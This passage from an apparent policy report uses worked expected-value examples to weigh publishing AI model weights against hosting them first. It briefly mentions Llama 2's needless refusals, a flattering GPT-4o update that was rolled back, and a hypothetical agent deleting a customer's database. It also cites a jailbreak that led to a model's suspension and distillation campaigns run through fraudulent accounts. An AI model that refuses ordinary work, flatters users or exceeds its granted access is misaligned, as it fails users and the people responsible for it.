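Suppose instead that the developer could withdraw every copy after the first period, and that open use would always reveal the fault by then. The first period is still worth 10 − 6 = 4. In the second, the developer leaves the model open if it is sound, which has a 90% chance, and withdraws it if it is faulty, which is worth nothing. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 10 = 9 on average. The total is 4 + 9 = 13, so the ability to reverse the release is worth 13 − 8 = 5.

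Reversibility also makes riskier releases worthwhile. A permanent release has a positive expected value only if the chance of a fault is below one in six, but for a reversible release the threshold is two in seven. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, found a similar effect in a two-period model of AI adoption. If people can learn about a technology's harms only by using it, and can abandon it later, adopting it may make sense even when they expect a loss at first. If they can't abandon it, optimists should be more cautious, while pessimists may still want to adopt it on a small scale to learn more. Small-scale adoption is difficult with published weights, because a developer cannot limit how many people copy them.

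The developer cannot withdraw the weights after release, but it can host the model for the first period and then decide whether to open it. This gives up the first period's benefit of 10 but avoids that period's expected harm. Let *d* be the probability that hosting reveals the fault if there is one. A sound model, which is 90% likely, brings 10 in the second period. A faulty model brings 10 − 60 = −50 if the developer fails to detect the fault, and nothing if the developer detects it and keeps the model closed. The expected value of waiting is therefore 9 − 5(1 − *d*), or 4 + 5*d*. This is more than the 8 expected from releasing immediately only if hosting has a greater than 80% chance of revealing the fault.

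### Where the disagreement lies

Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Assumption | Open now | Host first, fault found half the time | Host first, fault always found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 8 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Existing open models or better defences halve the added harm | 14 | 8 | 9 |
| The harm is twice as large | −4 | 3.5 | 9 |
| Hosting already provides half of the first period's benefit | 3 | 6.5 | 9 |
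| The weights stay in use for ten periods instead of two | 40 | 58.5 | 81 |

Detection matters most to people who want developers to host a model before opening it. Hosting might well pass the 80% test for ordinary faults, but probably not for deliberate misuse of modified copies. Zuckerberg and his critics could agree on that and still disagree about whether the developer should then open the model immediately or never open it.

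A release adds less harm if people who want to do harm already have another model. Suppose the added harm falls to a share *m* of the original 60. Opening now is then worth 20 − 12*m*. Hosting first with perfect detection is still worth 9, so it is better only if *m* is above 11/12. If existing models already allow even a tenth of the harm, opening now is slightly better.

But substitutes also reduce the benefits of a release. A hospital that can already run a rival's open model gains less from a new one. If rivals provide half the benefit as well as half the harm, every figure in the example halves and the threshold returns to 80%. A developer that calls its release harmless because similar models exist should also ask how much good the release adds.

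The size of the harm depends partly on defences. If hospitals and software companies prepared well enough to halve the damage, being able to reverse the release would be worth 2 instead of 5. Gans similarly found that when adoption is reversible and people learn by doing, investing in protection reduces the value of learning about harm.

A two-period example may mislead most about how much is lost by waiting, since hosting for one period uses up half of the model's life. Meta hosted Muse Spark 1.2 for about ten weeks. If people use its weights for two years, the wait takes up only about a tenth of that time. If the example had ten periods and the developer hosted the model for one, the developer would need to detect only about 9% of faults for the wait to be worthwhile. The 80% figure is probably too high a requirement, although a short wait may also reveal less, and users may get most of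 the benefit early, before better models arrive.

Economists whose models allow for gradual adoption also tend to favour some delay. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2024) found that society should adopt a technology gradually when it can learn about the risks over time. They also found that if the potential damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly. Zuckerberg draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the pace of AI, because he worries about losing a lead to competitors.

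The example also leaves out what the developer can learn from an open release and apply to its next model. If those lessons were worth 2 more than the lessons from hosting, opening now would be worth 10, which is more than hosting first is worth even with perfect detection. Defenders of successive open releases rely on this kind of benefit. Meta learned such a lesson from Llama 2's needless refusals, though it could probably have learned it from a hosted chatbot too.

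### A small chance of catastrophe

Suppose publishing the weights also has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster that hosting would have prevented, with a loss of 20,000. The expected loss is 20, so opening now is worth 8 − 20 = −12.

If hosting first always reveals the ordinary fault but never the catastrophic danger, the developer still publishes nine times out of ten, and the plan is worth 9 − 18 = −9. Keeping the model hosted for good is better, since it is worth zero. Hosting first becomes worthwhile again only if it also reveals the catastrophic danger at least half the time.

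Being able to withdraw the weights might not help much here, because withdrawal could not undo an epidemic that had already started. It would be valuable, though, if a small attack gave warning of a larger one.

If the chance of disaster is one in 10,000, the expected loss is only 2 and opening now is worth 6. The decision depends on whether the risk is closer to one in 1,000 or one in 10,000, and nobody has enough experience of comparable releases to know. According to the OECD chapter, decision-makers may not know the probability of a catastrophe, but waiting can still help if it gives them a better estimate.

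### How reversible hosting is

This report has so far treated hosted releases as fully reversible. The suspension of Fable 5 came close to that, since Anthropic was able to disable the model three days after launch. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company trained a new filter before restoring access. The filter blocks the reported jailbreak more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

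But the shutdown may have prevented very little harm. According to Anthropic, every model it tested could write the same demonstration of an attack, including its own much weaker models and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot. If so, that jailbreak added almost no harm, because other models could already do the same thing. The ability to reverse a release is worth much more when the model can do something others cannot.

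A developer that hosts a model can lose the ability to reverse its release if someone steals the weights. *Open letters about AI development* (Willison, 2026) quotes the July 2026 industry letter in defence of open models, which warned that closed ones "can be breached, misused, or fail" in ways outsiders cannot detect. Suppose the example includes a 5% chance that a thief takes the weights at the start of the hosted period and does as much harm with them as a public release would. A fault could then cause harm before the developer decided whether to publish, and a decision not to publish would not stop the thief. Hosting first would have to reveal about 91% of faults, instead of 80%, to be better than releasing the weights now. The assumption about harm is pessimistic, because one thief will usually do less harm than everyone who might download a public model. Still, a developer that hosts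 a dangerous model needs very good security.

Competitors can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own model on its answers, a form of distillation. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Anthropic thinks that such copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that publishing their weights would multiply the danger.

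Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from copying Claude, and outsiders cannot easily check its accusations. *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that OpenAI also accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation. *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports that when US officials made similar claims about Kimi K3, researchers objected that there was no evidence.

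Hosts can make this kind of copying harder. The Taiwanese newspaper 自由時報 cites a November 2026 Reuters report that OpenAI and Anthropic had made it hard enough that Moonshot was turning to models from Google and Meta (*OpenAI、Anthropic反蒸餾奏效 中國Kimi遭爆轉向Google、Meta模型*, 2026). A host can also end the copying by shutting the model down, though competitors keep whatever they have already collected. Distillation therefore weakens the advantage of hosting without removing it, because distilling a model takes time and computing power and produces an imperfect copy, whereas anyone can copy published weights exactly.

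Users can make a model hard to withdraw even when the host has every copy. OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025. Some users were distraught, and Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes one who said the model had helped them through anxiety and depression. Within days, OpenAI's CEO, Sam Altman, promised to bring it back. OpenAI retired it from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, when only 0.1% of users were choosing it each day (OpenAI, 2026). Even then, some people were building their own versions, according to *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026).

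In April 2025, OpenAI took about a day to roll back the flattering update to the same model, before many people could have come to depend on that version. Withdrawing the model for good took six months. OpenAI could presumably have acted much faster in an emergency, but the delay fits O'Brien and colleagues' worry about withdrawing models that people depend on.

### Who has to prove what

Anyone can make a release look unacceptable by imagining a large enough disaster, so governments need a standard of evidence for blocking releases. Dries Buytaert, who founded the open-source publishing system Drupal, proposes a demanding one in *Responsibility follows control* (2026). He would let developers publish weights by default and let a government block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make catastrophic harm much easier and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the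 danger. He counts only mass casualties or something comparable as catastrophic, which excludes fraud and ordinary product failures.

Buytaert mainly argues that other people still make important decisions after a release. Suppose a company builds an agent on an open model and the agent deletes a customer's database. The company chose to give the agent that access, and could have limited its permissions or required a person to approve each deletion. Buytaert would therefore make developers responsible for testing, websites for showing where a model came from, product builders for permissions, and users for deliberate misuse. He compares this to road safety, where governments set separate rules for carmakers, drivers and bars. He also fears that rules only the largest companies can meet would protect those companies from competition without making anyone safer.

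This works well for the agent, because the company wants to keep its customers, but badly for a criminal who runs the model at home, because the person misusing the product also builds it and sets its permissions. Buytaert recognises that a release could be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that an open model had crossed his threshold for catastrophic harm, but he thought one eventually would.

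Critics can reply that clear evidence may come too late, since people may make a model more dangerous after its release. Outside assessments can also take time. CAISI, for example, published its assessment of GLM-5.3 only after Z.ai had released the weights. If it had revealed a catastrophic danger, a government could no longer have blocked the release.

The example also shows why it is risky for a government to require near certainty of disaster before blocking a release. If the harm from the disaster would be 20,000, even a one in 2,500 chance of it cancels out the value of 8 from opening now. A government with that rule would therefore allow many releases whose expected harm exceeds their expected benefit. But requiring developers to prove a model safe could amount to a permanent ban, because no test can prove that.

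Buytaert's second question is harder for his critics to dismiss. The US government could have stopped an American company from publishing a model like GLM-5.3, but that would not have stopped Z.ai. Blocking a release achieves little if an equally dangerous model is about to appear elsewhere, and more if the model is well ahead of every open rival. But that is also when we have the least experience of what people might do with it.

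A government could reasonably ask for less evidence to delay a release than to ban it, because it can lift a delay but nobody can take back published weights. According to Buytaert, Amodei denies wanting to ban open models and supports mandatory safety testing for sufficiently capable models, whether open or closed. A delay for such tests could still do lasting damage if users committed to a rival's model in the meantime or officials kept renewing the delay. A fixed expiry date would help, because the government would then need stronger evidence to extend the delay.
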